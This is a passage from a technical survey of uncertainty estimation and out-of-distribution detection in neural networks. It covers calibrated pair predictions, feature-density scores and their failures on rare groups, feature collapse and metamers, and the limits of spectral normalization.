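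Johnson and colleagues prove that a network predicts pairs with calibrated probabilities exactly when, for each group of inputs it treats alike, it gives both the right average probability and the right variance around it. The result holds whatever the shape of the true function. In a simulation where the model was too simple to fit part of the curve, an ensemble and a Gaussian process became confident and wrong there, while the estimate from pairs matched the actual error. The method also gave well-calibrated variances on photographs that several people had labelled.

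*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to k outcomes per input. It shows that if a predictor is within ε of perfect calibration on k outcomes, its estimate of the average i-th power of the true probability is off by at most iε/2. Two outcomes are thus enough to estimate the mean and the variance, and further outcomes reveal more about the shape of the distribution.

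Pairs of outcomes reveal ignorance that density and posterior variance both miss. In the earlier example, a treatment helps only one of two kinds of patient, and the two kinds have identical features. If doctors could record two independent courses of treatment for each patient, the two outcomes would always agree. The estimated variance would then be 0.25, whereas the posterior variance was close to zero.

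The second outcome can be hard to obtain in practice. Two experts can label the same photograph independently, but a patient who has recovered can't fall ill again under identical conditions. An agent with a mentor might ask two mentors about the same situation, which would double the number of queries. The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs from the training distribution. For a new kind of input, the network is extrapolating as much when it predicts pairs as when it predicts a single outcome.

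### Joint predictions of inputs and outcomes

Aldomà and colleagues, who treat "domain uncertainty" as a separate kind, argue that a system should model inputs and outcomes jointly:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

The first factor is a density of inputs and the second is the usual prediction. The researchers base their case partly on a test in which they trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in pictures of house numbers. The networks did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers than about the familiar photographs. The researchers conclude that disagreement among predictions cannot replace a check on whether the input belongs to the domain.

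This is a good reason to compute both factors, but multiplying them loses information. A density of 0.01 with a label probability of 0.9 gives the same product as a density of 0.018 with a label probability of 0.5, even though the first input is less familiar and the second is more ambiguous. The density also keeps its units, so the joint model doesn't convert it into an equivalent number of examples.

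Aldomà and colleagues also discuss an earlier proposal by Osband and colleagues, in which a network makes joint predictions across several inputs. This proposal is closer to the method of Johnson and colleagues because, unlike a density of inputs, joint predictions can express how learning one outcome would change the prediction of another. A density could still help decide when to rely on an estimate from pairs, since the guarantee for that estimate covers only inputs like those in training.

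## Low density without ignorance: rare groups and rare classes

Low feature density need not indicate ignorance, since some inputs have it only because they are rare in the training set. Suppose a hospital trains a network on a million chest X-rays, and ten thousand of them show a pacemaker. Those ten thousand may be enough for the network to learn to read such images, yet a density score can mark most of them as unfamiliar even though they belong to the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an input from a sparse part of the training distribution need not indicate a distribution shift.

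### Classes with few examples

DDU multiplies each class's Gaussian by the class's share of the training set, so it is more likely to flag inputs from small classes. If the training set in the earlier cat and dog example had 1,000 cats and 99,000 dogs, the density at the cat mean would fall from 0.040 to 0.0008. The threshold that 99 percent of the training features exceed would still be about 0.0004, so a cat would pass only if its density were at least half the peak value for cats. DDU would flag 500 of the 1,000 cats (50 percent) and 500 of the 99,000 dogs (0.5 percent).

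With more features, the weights matter less. If there were 512 features and the engineer knew the true means and covariances, DDU would flag about 2 percent of the cats and 1 percent of the dogs. The smaller weight lowers a cat's log density by 4.6 whether there are two features or 512, but the standard deviation of ordinary cats' log density is 1 with two features and 16 with 512, so the drop is small in comparison.

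In practice the engineer has to estimate the covariances, and more features make the estimate worse. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, note that a covariance matrix estimated from n examples has rank at most n − 1. With 50 cats and 512 features, the estimated variance is zero in at least 463 directions. The matrix has no inverse, so engineers usually add a small constant to the variance in every direction. If a new cat differs even slightly from the training cats in one of those zero-variance directions, the score divides the difference by that small constant and returns a very large distance.

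Even 1,000 cats are too few to estimate the covariance well. If the features are Gaussian, the training cats' squared Mahalanobis distance from their own mean averages about 511, while new cats average about 1,050, because the estimated covariance fits random variation in the training sample. The fitted Gaussian is also more concentrated than the true one, which raises its density, but not by enough to offset the larger distances. A threshold taken from the training features would therefore flag almost every new cat. With 100,000 training cats, the two averages would be 512 and 515.

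*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a milder version of this gap. Across its experiments, a detector calibrated on training data flagged familiar inputs 1.94 times as often as intended. The paper attributes the excess to a change in feature variance between training and test data. Correcting for a shift in the feature mean did not help.

### A rare subgroup inside a large class

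A class with plenty of examples can still contain a rare group that nobody has labelled. Suppose a share p of the class is displaced by a distance Δ from the rest along one feature direction, and both parts have variance s² along it. The class mean is then a distance (1 − p)Δ from the centre of the rare group, and the variance of the whole class along this direction is s² + p(1 − p)Δ². At the centre of the rare group, the squared Mahalanobis distance in this direction is

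d² = (1 − p)²Δ² / (s² + p(1 − p)Δ²)

For a group that makes up 1 percent of the class, d² is about 20 when Δ is five standard deviations and 49 when it is ten. As Δ grows further, s² becomes negligible and d² approaches (1 − p)/p, which is 99. The distance is bounded because the rare group itself adds to the variance. At this limit, the density is about 3 × 10²¹ times lower than at the class mean.

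Now compare the leverage, which measures how weakly the training data pin down a linear model's prediction. For a class of N examples it equals (1 + d²)/N. Since 1 + (1 − p)/p = 1/p, the leverage at the ceiling is 1/(pN), or one divided by the number of examples in the group. A model that had learned about the group as a separate category would have the same leverage. In a class of 100,000:

| Group's share of the class | Examples in the group | Highest d² at its centre | Leverage there |
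|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 99 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 0.01 |

The posterior variance for the 1 percent group is a thousandth of the noise variance, so a linear output layer has ample data on that group even though its density score looks extreme.

These figures describe the centre of the group and a single direction. With 512 features, ordinary variation in the other directions adds about 511 to the squared distance of every member of the class, which makes the displacement somewhat harder to detect. A threshold that flags 1 percent of the class would then flag about 60 percent of the rare group and 0.4 percent of the rest. A typical member of the group would have a leverage of 0.0061, against 0.0051 for the rest of the class, so the posterior variance is only about 20 percent higher in the group. Its members are still about 150 times as likely to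 be flagged.

Some displacements of the features don't affect the prediction. The final layer computes the class scores from the features z as Wz + b, where W has one row per class. Adding a vector v to z leaves every score unchanged if Wv = 0. With ten classes and 512 features, there are at least 502 independent directions in which v can point. If the rare group differs from the rest of its class only along such a direction, the network classifies both equally well, but the density score still depends on the displacement.

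Peng and colleagues found that classes with few examples often vary more than common classes in directions that the class scores ignore. They use this to argue for distance scores, since an outlier may also differ from the training data only in those directions. The argument is sound, but we can't tell from a distance score whether such a difference comes from an outlier or from harmless variation in a rare group.

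Low leverage does not guarantee accuracy, because the model applies one linear rule to the whole class. If the outcome depends on the features differently in the rare group, predictions there can be wrong despite high confidence.

### One threshold for all groups

A small group has almost no influence on a shared threshold. If a group makes up a share π of the data, and the detector flags a fraction f of the group, a fraction r of everyone else and a fraction α overall, then α = πf + (1 − π)r, and therefore

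f − α = (1 − π)(f − r)

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) derive the same identity for a related problem in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. For a group with a 1 percent share, the factor 1 − π is 0.99, so the group bears nearly the whole difference between its scores and everyone else's. The overall flag rate also depends on the mix of inputs. In the example with 1,000 cats and 99,000 dogs, DDU flags 1 percent of the animals, but it would flag 25 percent if half the animals were cats after deployment.

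Rarity is only one reason groups have different scores. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied a single threshold meant to flag 5 percent of familiar images. One of their scores used nearest-neighbour distances between vectors of class scores rather than between feature vectors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the threshold on this score flagged 28 percent of images in the worst-affected class and none in some others, even though all 100 classes have the same number of training images. On traffic signs, it flagged 68 percent of images in the worst-affected class.

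In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and assign it a class. The study used a Mahalanobis distance in feature space, which is closer to DDU. Lee, Park and Kang set one threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, then grouped the familiar objects by box size and whether the box touched the edge of the image. The false-alarm rate ranged across the groups from 0.05 to 20 percent on everyday photographs and from 0 to 37 percent on driving scenes. A car at the edge of the image has less typical features, even though its class is familiar.

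### Tests on long-tailed training sets

A training set is long-tailed if a few classes, the head, have most of the examples and many others, the tail, have few. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest. All six detectors they tested did worse on the long-tailed version. With a threshold that caught 95 percent of outliers, softmax confidence also flagged 53 percent of familiar images as outliers after balanced training and 66 percent after long-tailed training. For a network that had also trained on examples of outliers, the rate rose from 15 to 35 percent.

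When Wang and colleagues plotted the features of that second network, images from tail classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with outliers, while head classes such as airplanes were separate from them. This suggests that the extra false alarms mostly involve tail classes, but the paper doesn't break them down by class. None of the six detectors used feature density. The long-tailed set also has only about a quarter as many images, so the smaller amount of data could explain part of the decline.

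Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, saw the same overlap in a network trained from scratch. Their plots showed a clearer separation when the network had first trained on a large, varied collection of other images. Although they too used a softmax score for detection, their finding matters for density because a pretrained network may know a good deal about horses from its earlier training. An engineer who fits a density only to the later, long-tailed dataset would still count horses as rare.

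Peng and colleagues did test feature-space distances. They took a classifier trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with ordinary log loss and a correction for class frequency, and computed four versions of the Mahalanobis score from the same network. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks an outlier above a familiar image:

| Covariance | AUROC, raw features | AUROC, features rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
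| One per class | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Shared by all classes | 0.45 | 0.86 |

With raw features and a covariance for each class, as in DDU, the score did slightly worse than guessing. Sharing one covariance across classes helped only after the features were scaled to the same length. The paper's explanation is that tail classes had longer feature vectors, 1.13 to 1.49 times as long in the plotted networks, so the score counted length as unfamiliarity. The networks lacked DDU's spectral normalization. The results show that a poor distance measure can make a usable feature map look useless, but the paper gives no false-alarm rates by class, so we can't tell how many of the errors were on tail classes.

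In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that feature-vector length also distorts the score in networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In one accurate network, images with long feature vectors received high outlier scores whether or not they were outliers. The lengths varied much more, both between and within classes, than they would have if the features had been Gaussian with a shared covariance.

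Outlier detectors of other kinds can also over-select minority groups of people. According to *FairOD* (2020), a minority's outlier scores rise as the majority grows relative to it. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a face-image dataset in which African Americans made up less than 15 percent of the images but many of the outliers. Its detector flags images that a network compresses poorly, and the paper conjectures that the network uses its limited capacity for the features of larger groups. It also suggests causes unrelated to group size, including errors in the group labels and highly variable items such as hats.

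### When a flag on a rare input is right

Rare groups often do have higher error rates, so extra flags may be justified. Wang and colleagues report that a network trained on a long-tailed version of ImageNet correctly classified 54 percent of images from head classes but only 21 percent from tail classes. Octadion and colleagues studied Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which nearly all the waterbirds in the training images appear over water. An ordinary classifier was right only 51 percent of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, about the same as guessing, so an agent would have good reason to ask for help with every such image.

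Over-flagging therefore means flagging an input whose expected excess error is below the level the engineer accepts without help. The engineer chooses this level first, and if the agent has a mentor, excess error is measured against the mentor's action. A group's over-flagging rate is the share of its members that receive such flags, so a score can flag one group more than another without over-flagging either.

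Suppose DDU flags 500 cats and the engineer accepts an excess error of up to 5 percentage points. If every flagged cat has an excess error of 1 point, all 500 flags are over-flags, and if every one has an excess error of 30 points, none are. The average excess error doesn't determine how many flags are over-flags. If 100 of the cats have an excess error of 30 points and the other 400 have none, the average is 6 points, which is above the limit, but 80 percent of the flags are over-flags.

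Density alone cannot show what a classifier does not know, because the classifier's error rate can change while density stays the same. In one comparison, Octadion and colleagues kept the feature map fixed and refitted only the final layer, using a balanced mix of birds and backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 51 to 81 percent. A density fitted to the original training features would give every image the same score before and after the refitting, so a flag that was right for the first classifier could be an over-flag for the second.

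### Remedies

Giving every class the same weight in the density removes the direct penalty on small classes. In the two-feature example, DDU would then flag 1 percent of the cats and 1 percent of the dogs. With 512 features the gain is slight, because the unequal weights had raised the false-alarm rate for cats only from 1 to 2 percent. Equal weights also remove information about how much data each class has, so a class with five examples could look as familiar as one with five million. They don't help an unlabelled subgroup, because it has no weight of its own to correct.

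A shared covariance uses examples from every class, which solves the rank problem if there are enough examples in total. But it introduces another error if some classes vary more than others. For example, if a class has 20 percent more variance than average in each of 512 directions, a threshold that flags 1 percent of an average class would flag about 74 percent of this one. Müller and Hein found that rescaling the features to length 1 roughly halved their measure of how much the class variances differed in one network, from 0.26 to 0.12. This helps to explain why rescaling and sharing worked well together in the tests by Peng and colleagues. But the combination performed poorly with the same kind of classifier on a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, where it raised the AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.63.

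Sharing the covariance also makes the subgroup problem worse. With ten classes of equal size, a group that makes up 1 percent of one class adds a tenth as much to the shared variance as to the variance of its own class. If the other nine classes vary little in that direction, the maximum squared distance at the group's centre rises from 99 to 990. Fitting two Gaussians to the class would fix this if the engineer knew about the subgroup or had an algorithm that could find it.

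With a separate threshold for each group, a detector compares each input only with others in the same group. Lee and colleagues compute an object's familiarity score, count how many of n held-out scores from its group are no higher, add 1 and divide by n + 1. They flag the object if the result is at most 0.05. Whichever familiarity score is used, this keeps the false-alarm rate in each group at or below 5 percent on average, provided a new familiar object is statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones. In their experiments, which took the held-out scores from the detector's training images, the highest false-alarm rate in any group fell from 20 to 7 percent on everyday photographs and from 37 to 5 percent on driving scenes. On the everyday photographs, the AUROC also rose from 0.74 to 0.92 because the detector no longer compared small objects with large ones.

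This method requires the detector to know which group an input belongs to, so it can work with box size but not with unlabelled subgroups. The method also needs enough examples from each group. With 50 held-out scores, the lowest possible result is 1/51, or about 2 percent, so a 1 percent threshold would never flag anything. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that very small classes cannot support a meaningful threshold of their own. They set a threshold for each predicted class and report false-alarm rates between 5.0 and 6.1 percent for every class of CIFAR-100. With about 100 test images per class, chance alone would make the rates on fresh images vary more than this, by around 2 percentage points, so they almost certainly set and checked the thresholds on the same images.

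A lenient threshold for a rare class also admits more of the outliers that the network assigns to that class. Guarrera and colleagues found that, for the nearest-neighbour score, class-specific thresholds raised the average share of missed outliers from 49 to 61 percent on traffic signs but lowered it from 77 to 71 percent on CIFAR-100.

Flags can have equal false-alarm rates across groups without matching where the network makes errors. Octadion and colleagues used thresholds to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the right one 90 percent of the time. With one shared threshold, the sets contained the right label for 89 percent of all images in one setting, but for only 51 percent of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds closed most of these gaps by giving the worst group longer lists, so the system expressed more uncertainty where it made more mistakes. By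 contrast, separate thresholds on a density score flag the same share of every group, even if the network is guessing on one of them, so they can replace over-flagging with missed alarms.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids fitting a Gaussian. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) scores an input by the distance from its features to those of the k-th nearest training example, measured by the angle between the feature vectors. If a rare group has more than k members close together, the score of an input from that group no longer depends on how far the group lies from the rest of its class. Suppose the group has 1,000 members, the rest of the class has 99,000, and both have the same spread. The rare group is 99 times sparser, so the distance to the k-th neighbour is longer by a factor of about 99^(1/m), where m is the number of dimensions in which the features vary. That factor is 10 in two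 dimensions, 1.6 in ten and 1.05 in a hundred. If the group has fewer than k members, the k-th neighbour lies outside it and the distance increases sharply.

In theory, nearest-neighbour distance is the best of these remedies for a subgroup of moderate size. The evidence from Guarrera and colleagues is less encouraging about differences between classes. With one threshold, their nearest-neighbour score flagged 28 percent of images in the worst-affected CIFAR-100 class, while one based on the highest class score flagged 16 percent. On traffic signs, the figures were 68 and 24 percent. However, they measured distance between class scores, and using features might give different results.

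*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that correcting the threshold automatically as new inputs arrive cannot always work without labels. It constructs two situations, one in which familiar inputs have drifted harmlessly and one in which outliers resembling rare familiar inputs have joined the stream. The unlabelled inputs have exactly the same distribution in both, so any method that uses only those inputs must treat the two situations alike.

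The engineer can use a few labels to test whether the flags on a group are warranted. Suppose an expert labels 50 flagged members of the group, chosen at random, and finds that the network was right about all of them. If the network's error rate on such inputs were 6 percent or more, the chance of 50 correct answers would be less than 5 percent. The engineer can then be fairly confident that the average error rate is below 6 percent, however low the density, although a few inputs in the group may still be much harder than the rest.

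## Ignorance without low density: new inputs that look familiar to the network

A density score can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a high density to an input that the network has learned nothing about. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified new pictures of them with 95 percent accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features fell almost entirely among those of the cats, and a Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. An agent that asked for help when density was low would ask about dogs hardly more often than about the three classes it was trained on.

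### What training leaves out

The training loss depends on the features only through the class scores. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, a network might use fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. If the class scores depend on nothing else, the loss is the same whether or not the features also record what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so training doesn't reward the network for keeping that information. Similarly, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that log loss rewards features that predict the label but gives no incentive to represent every aspect of the input that bears on the class.

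Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, measured how much information training removes. The data were photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures, and covered 277 species in 40 biological families. Sevetlidis started from a pretrained network, trained some copies to name the family and others to name the species, and then froze the features. A linear classifier fitted to the frozen features tried to recover both labels:

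| Features | Family accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Trained on families, 64 features | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Trained on families, 512 features | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Trained on species, 64 features | 0.77 | 0.52 |

Training a 64-feature network on families made the family easier to recover but removed much of the information about species. The small number of features doesn't fully explain the loss, because a 64-feature network trained on species kept more. A 512-feature network trained on families kept most of the species information it started with, although its labels didn't require it. Collapse can therefore be partial. A linear classifier can also miss information that the features encode nonlinearly.

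An engineer can't tell from high accuracy which distinctions a network has kept. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this by adding a feature that the final layer doesn't use. The predictions stay the same, but the features now contain information that they lacked before. Two networks could therefore make the same prediction for every image, including those of dogs, while a density score flags the dogs in one network and misses them in the other.

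Some training losses actively reward collapse. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied networks that end in a Gaussian process. The loss for these networks includes the term

log det(K + σ²I)

where K contains the kernel values between the features of the training inputs. Take two inputs and σ² = 0.01. If their features are far apart, the kernel value between them is 0 and the term is 0.02. If their features nearly coincide, with a kernel value of 0.99, the term is −3.2. Lower is better, so the loss pulls features together unless the labels require them to be apart. In a demonstration with two inputs and two classes, an unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a line. A point that had been far from both classes landed on top of one of them.

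### Inputs with the same features get the same score

If two inputs x and x′ have the same features, then f(x) = f(x′), and any score s computed from the features gives

s(f(x)) = s(f(x′))

This holds for DDU's density, the distance to the nearest neighbour, softmax entropy, the variance of a Bayesian final layer and any combination of them. A better density estimate doesn't help. To separate the two inputs, an engineer needs information that hasn't passed through z, such as the output of an earlier layer, the features of another network or a reading from another sensor.

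The loss can even happen before the network receives the image. Models that process images and text usually shrink large images first. If the software replaced each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average, the values 100 and 100 would give the same result as 90 and 110. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this principle with real resizing software to build pairs of images that become identical, bit for bit, when shrunk, even though the same question has opposite correct answers for the two originals. They proved that a model's average accuracy on such a pair is exactly one half, however long it reasons or however often it re-examines the shrunken image. Their method can build such pairs for 17 of the 20 preprocessing set-ups they examined.

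Usually the features of familiar and new inputs overlap without being identical. If a detector sees equal numbers of both, its accuracy is at most

½ · (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of features. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Cakiroglu and colleagues use this standard identity for pairs of images, but it applies equally to two groups. For example, if the groups differ in a single Gaussian feature with a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 1 apart, TV is 0.38 and the best possible accuracy is 69 percent. To reach even that, the detector would have to know where the new inputs lie, and a density fitted only to the training data doesn't provide this.

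Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested whether they could use a score computed from the shrunken image to decide when to put more effort into a question, such as by looking again at higher resolution. Extra effort helped on some ordinary questions and not on others, but none of the scores they tried did better than always accepting the first answer.

### Discarded features and outweighed features

A feature score can miss a new input for two reasons. The network may have discarded the information that distinguishes it, or the information may be present but outweighed by variation in other features. Li and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet to estimate the size of each problem.

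To measure how much information was missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and new images, using labels that said which were which. An ordinary detector doesn't have these labels. They then tested the classifier on further images from the same sources, and they treat its remaining error as error that no feature score could remove. The images in ImageNet-OOD, which show classes missing from the training labels, were among the hardest new images. The error shrank slowly as models got larger. The largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5 percent, measured as 1 minus the AUROC.

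If a fraction κ of the new images have features distributed exactly like those of familiar images, and a score separates the rest perfectly, the AUROC is 1 − κ/2. In this model, the 5 percent error means that one new image in ten is undetectable. The real overlap may be spread more evenly across the new images. The 5 percent is also an estimate, not a strict limit, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one cannot.

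In a density score, the other features can outweigh the one that distinguishes new inputs. Suppose all features are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, and new inputs differ from familiar ones by five standard deviations in one feature. That feature alone would give an AUROC above 0.999. In a Mahalanobis score over all the features, random variation in the others hides much of the difference, as it did for the rare subgroup. The AUROC is about 0.95 with 32 features and about 0.71 with 512, although no information has been lost.

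Li and colleagues found the same effect in real features. For each set of new images, they used the answers to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers they tested, it closed nearly the whole gap to the classifier trained with the answers. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting texture and iNaturalist images, so an engineer who doesn't know what the new inputs will look like can't choose the directions in advance.

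Training on examples of unfamiliar things has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and added an "other" class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network put bottles and cans in "other", but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Discarded and outweighed features need opposite remedies. If the network keeps more information about its input, a new kind of input is less likely to be undetectable, but the added directions may have nothing to do with what makes that input new.

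### Very different images with nearly the same features

The dogs resembled cats, but Jacobsen and colleagues showed that two images can get the same class probabilities without looking alike. They built an invertible network, so they could recover the input image exactly from the output. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers served as class scores and the classifier ignored the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18. A search for images with matching scores gave similar results for an ordinary ResNet-152.

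These images match in their class scores but not in all their features. The invertible network's unused outputs still differed, so a density fitted to the whole output might have revealed the difference. The experiment is therefore direct evidence against softmax confidence but only indirect evidence against feature density.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the network's features at a chosen stage were almost the same as for a natural image. They call the resulting image a model metamer. Each stage receives only the output of earlier stages, so all later stages match too. When people sorted metamers from the late stages of ten vision networks into 16 categories, they did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like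 noise. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training with labels is not the only cause.

If a metamer's features matched those of a natural image exactly, DDU would give both the same density. Real metamers match only approximately, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies small mismatches in directions where the training features hardly vary. Feather and colleagues did not compute density scores, so we don't know how many of their metamers would pass a DDU threshold. Metamers also come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often an agent would meet such inputs by chance.

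Different networks tend to ignore different things. Feather and colleagues found that a network's metamers were hard for people to recognize when they were also hard for other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that matching the features of several networks at once generally made the metamers more recognizable, except with some combinations of transformers. This suggests that a second network could distinguish some inputs that the first one confuses. It would not help with inputs that both confuse, such as dogs and cats if neither network has any reason to tell them apart.

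The kind of confusion researchers find also depends on how they search. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while keeping a chosen network response the same. At every layer, it found images farther from the reference than metamers and typical natural images were. Other networks could recognize many of these images, including some from late layers, where ordinary metamers are usually unrecognizable.

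Rotating an image or adding noise to it can also move its features next to those of the wrong class. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) reports that, for a ResNet-50 trained with labels, the nearest unaltered image in feature space belonged to a different class for 13 percent of rotated images and 42 percent of noisy ones. This was after a step that aligned the altered features with the clean ones. The rates were much lower for models trained by other methods, including some that used no labels. The nearest neighbour may still be far away, so a density score could flag some of these images.

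Similar features can still contain the information needed to tell inputs apart. *UISearch* (2025) compares the features that several large image models give to screenshots of software. For one model, the average cosine similarity between screenshots was 0.94, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The paper concludes that the model can't distinguish the screens. But the vectors (6, 1) and (6, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and their second coordinates separate them. A Mahalanobis score subtracts the mean and rescales each direction, so the large shared component wouldn't affect it. Training a classifier on the features, as Li and colleagues did, is a better test of whether information is missing.

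### What the bi-Lipschitz remedy guarantees

DDU's residual connections and spectral normalization are meant to prevent collapse, and networks that have them often do better. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on pictures of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older designs without these restrictions, but were separate in a ResNet-18 with both.

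van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on pictures of house numbers. With the restrictions, the AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one type of Gaussian-process layer and from 0.876 to 0.958 for another. However, the unrestricted networks also had a different architecture, so the restrictions may not account for the whole improvement. Researchers still use this remedy, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

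The theory behind the remedy is weaker than these results suggest. Spectral normalization only limits how much a layer can stretch distances. A layer whose weights are all zero meets any such limit and gives every input the same output. The lower bound comes from the residual connection, f(x) = x + g(x). If L is the most that g can stretch any distance, the triangle inequality gives the factor of 1 − L per block in the bounds of Liu and colleagues:

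‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖x − x′‖

With L = 0.5, the block keeps at least half of every distance. (An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the bound as 1/(1 + L), or two thirds, but g(x) = −0.5x is a counterexample because the block then keeps only half.) If L is 1 or more, there is no guarantee, because g(x) = −x would cancel the input.

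In practice, the limit is usually well above 1. Smith and colleagues report that earlier methods typically set it between 3 and 6 because this worked better. Batch normalization, which SNGP leaves unrestricted, can stretch distances further. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch normalization layers that stretched them by a factor of up to about 12.

Down-sampling breaks the lower bound even if L is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the network used by van Amersfoort and colleagues reduces them to 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no function from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. If the network were linear, the image could change in at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 independent directions without affecting the features.

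Almost the same argument works for a real, nonlinear network if we take small steps. At each step, we move the image a distance ε in a direction that leaves the features unchanged to first order, then recompute the directions. After N steps, the image can have moved a distance of about Nε, while the features have changed by an amount proportional to only Nε². Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps covers the same distance with half the change in features, so we can make that change as small as we like.

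In convolutional networks, the loss happens where a layer keeps only every second pixel. A row of pixels with values 0, 255, 0, 255 becomes 0, 0, and so does a row of four black pixels. Coarse patterns survive this step. Smith and colleagues prove that, with L below 1, a residual block preserves distances between blurred versions of two images if the images differ mainly in coarse patterns. The result covers a whole network only if this condition also holds at the intermediate layers.

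When Smith and colleagues checked pictures of clothing, the condition held for 86 percent of the inputs but for only about 18 to 54 percent of the cases at later layers. The contraction behind the conclusion held more consistently, in every case they checked with the limit L below 1 and in at least 85 percent of cases with larger limits. But it held about as often without spectral normalization as with a limit of 9, so it doesn't explain what such loose normalization adds.

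Those checks used ordinary images from standard datasets. A deliberate search found pairs of very different images with nearly the same features, including pairs that differed in coarse patterns. Blurring the features after each block kept the coarse patterns from collapsing but greatly reduced accuracy.

Even if a network preserves distances between inputs, those distances must reflect the differences that matter for its task. Suppose an agent photographs medicine labels in black and white at 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A new camera makes every pixel brighter by 0.1, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × 224 = 22.4. Erasing a black decimal point three pixels wide and three high moves the image a distance of only 3, but changes the dose on the label from 1.5 mg to 15 mg. If the features preserved pixel distance exactly, the new camera would move them more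 than seven times as far as the missing decimal point would.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to ignore small changes in pixel values became more likely to miss changes that altered the correct label.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether a stricter restriction leads to better uncertainty scores. They trained networks on handwritten digits with restrictions of different strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. For DUQ, SNGP and DDU, stricter restrictions did not clearly improve how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. They did for a method that trains the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the image. Postels and colleagues suspect that pixel distance is the cause,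 since it means little for images, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

### When an invariance is harmless

A network is sometimes right to give different inputs the same features. If it reads medicine labels correctly with both the old camera and the new one, the change of camera should not make it less certain. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks and alter training images to make predictions insensitive to such changes. Images from the new camera are out-of-distribution, but their features should still have high density.

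Sevetlidis provides a criterion for the harmless cases. Features are sufficient for a task if a rule that receives only z can choose a best action for every input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. Inputs with the same z must therefore all share at least one best action, but not necessarily every best action. For example, if two actions are tied for best for one input and only the first is best for another, the features can merge the inputs because the rule can choose the first action for both.

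Whether the features can merge two inputs depends on the loss as well as the inputs. Suppose one patient has a 55 percent chance of a disease and another has a 95 percent chance. The features can merge the two patients if the task is to say whether each is more likely than not to have the disease, since the answer is yes for both, but not if the task is to report the probability.

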